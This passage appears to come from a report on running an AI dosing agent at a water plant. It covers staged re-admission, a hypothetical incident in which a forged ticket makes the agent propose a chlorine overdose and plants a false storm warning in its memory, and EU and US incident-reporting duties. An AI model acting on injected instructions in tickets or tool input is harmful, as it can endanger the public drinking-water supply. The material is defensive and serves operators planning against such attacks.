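The agent then goes back into service with new, read-only credentials. It calculates a dose every hour without sending it to the PLC, and staff compare it with the dose the PLC delivers. In the next stage, the agent recommends doses and an operator enters the ones they agree with. After that, the agent may set the dose itself, at first only between 2.0 and 2.2 mg/L, and later across the normal dry-weather range of 1.9 to 2.3 mg/L. Each stage needs a written condition for moving on and another for going back.

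A quiet week is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent makes *n* independent decisions without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 / *n*

A week of hourly doses gives 168 decisions and a limit of 1.8%, which would mean a wrong dose every two or three days. A month gives 720 decisions and a limit of 0.4%. The 1.8% limit is optimistic, because 168 decisions in the same dry week are not really independent. The plant should therefore keep the agent at the observing or advising stage until it has been through at least one storm. ENEOS, which was not recovering from an attack, had its operators review the AI's recommendations for six months before letting it control the valves.

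The agent's past good behaviour, however long, does not show how it will respond to the next hostile ticket, so the tests with reworded tickets have to continue. Meanwhile, the limits in the PLC keep the effects of a mistake small.

### One night at the water plant

Suppose that on a dry Monday night, an attacker uses a contractor's account to file a ticket falsely warning that storm water is about to reach the plant. The water is still using up 0.6 mg/L of chlorine, and the PLC limits dose increases to 0.2 mg/L an hour.

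| Time | Evidence | Decision | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 01:00 | Ticket warns of storm water; agent proposes 2.6 mg/L | Approve; the dose starts rising from 2.1 | Night operator |
| 03:00 | Alarm: reading is 1.8 mg/L, though storm water should have kept it near 1.5 | Test the water by hand | Night operator |
| 03:10 | Hand test also gives 1.8; no rain | Block the agent and set the PLC to a fixed 2.1 | Night operator |
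| 03:15 | Cause unknown | Disconnect the agent's computer but leave it on; copy logs and memory | On-call engineer |
| 03:35 | Commands match the agent's outputs; contractor did not write the ticket | Treat as an attack; revoke the contractor's account and the agent's keys | On-call engineer |
| 03:45 | Reading and hand test are back at 1.5 | Keep supplying water | Night operator |
| 04:00 | Chlorine peaked at about 1.9 mg/L | Inform the health authority; no public warning proposed | Plant manager |
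| 09:00 | PLC program, limits and safety settings match the known-good copy | Keep the PLC in service | Control engineer |
| 14:00 | Agent's notes repeat the storm warning | Save them, then restore the notes from before the ticket | Agent's supplier |
| Tue, before 03:35 | Forged ticket, dose records | Send the early warning required in the EU | Plant manager |
| Thu, before 03:35 | First assessment of cause and effects | Send the fuller notification | Plant manager |
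| Following Monday | Isolated copy ignores the ticket and its reworded versions | Let the agent observe, without write access | Control engineer |
| Five weeks later | No bad proposals, including during one storm | Let the agent advise | Plant manager |
| Three months later | Good advice, and no hijacking in repeated tests | Let it set doses from 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L | Plant manager |

The new setting at 03:10 matters as much as the block, because the PLC had already accepted 2.6 mg/L as its target. Without a new setting, it would have kept raising the dose until 03:30 and then held it at that level.

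The operator also has to expect the reading to keep rising for half an hour after the correction, because water dosed earlier is still on its way to the analyser. The reading peaks at about 1.93 mg/L around 03:40. An operator who did not know this might think the correction had failed and cut the dose far too much.

About 2,200 cubic metres of water received too much chlorine. The rate limit kept the excess small, and the hand test gave the operator enough confidence to act before anyone found the forged ticket. The operator's mistake at 01:00 was understandable, but phoning the contractor then would have prevented the incident.

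### Reporting duties in December 2026

The plant's legal duties depend on where it is. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in essential services, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require reports to CISA.

| | NIS2 | AI Act, Article 73 | CIRCIA |
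|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The waterworks | The AI system's provider | The waterworks |
| First deadline | Early warning within 24 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Later reports | Notification within 72 hours; final report a month after that | Complete report if the first was incomplete | Updates when there is new information |
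| In force? | Yes, through national laws due by October 2024 | In practice from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | No, the final rule is under review |
| Covers the example? | Probably | No | Probably, once in force |

NIS2 applies to most medium-sized and large suppliers of drinking water. An incident is significant, and so reportable, if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage to others. The extra chlorine in the example probably hurt nobody. US rules, for comparison, allow a yearly average of up to 4 mg/L. But someone who can change a town's chlorine dose could do considerable damage, so the plant should send the early warning. The plant must state in the warning whether it suspects a malicious act. A sufficiently serious mistake by the agent could also be reportable, because the directive does not require an attacker. The plant has to follow its own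 country's law implementing the directive, and some countries were late in adopting theirs.

Article 73 has a higher threshold, covering only serious incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Two hours of slightly over-chlorinated water does not qualify. If the agent had made people seriously ill, its provider would have to report the incident as soon as it established a likely link between the agent and the illness, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A waterworks that had built the agent itself could count as the provider.

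The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also bars the provider from investigating a serious incident in a way that alters the AI system and could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. Clearing the agent's memory could be such a change, which is a good reason to copy the memory before restoring it, though making a copy does not remove the duty to tell the authorities. The rule limits the provider's investigation and does not prevent the plant from cutting off a dangerous agent.

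The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the July amendment postponed only part of it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73. The duty therefore seems to apply to no systems until those rules start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

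Even then, it is uncertain whether the agent would be high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that, for AI in regulated products, the amendment excludes software used only for purposes such as optimisation or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The dosing agent would not qualify for that exclusion, but as a stand-alone system it comes under a different part of the Act. For that part, recital 55 describes safety components as those that protect people directly but are not needed for the system to function, such as water-pressure monitors. That wording would strengthen the supplier's argument that dosing is routine optimisation.

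Even for a high-risk system, Article 73 requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if it already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 addresses this overlap, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). The Commission had still not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timeline after the July amendment.

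CIRCIA has been law since 2022, but its duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) puts the likely effective date in early 2027. Until then, a US waterworks can report to CISA voluntarily, though other federal or state rules may require it to inform a regulator.

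CISA's 2024 draft of the reporting rules could change. It would cover about 316,000 organisations, and Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) describes criticism from lawmakers and industry that it is too broad. The draft includes water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. At 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the invented plant could supply tens of thousands of people, well above that threshold. It would also have to keep its records of the incident for two years (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

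Under the draft, the 72 hours start when the waterworks reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. In the example, that is probably 03:35, when the contractor denied writing the ticket. The incident must also be substantial, for example by having a serious impact on the safety of operations. A forged ticket that changed a town's chlorine dose probably qualifies. If the agent had raised the dose through its own error, CIRCIA would probably not apply, because the law covers only events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority".
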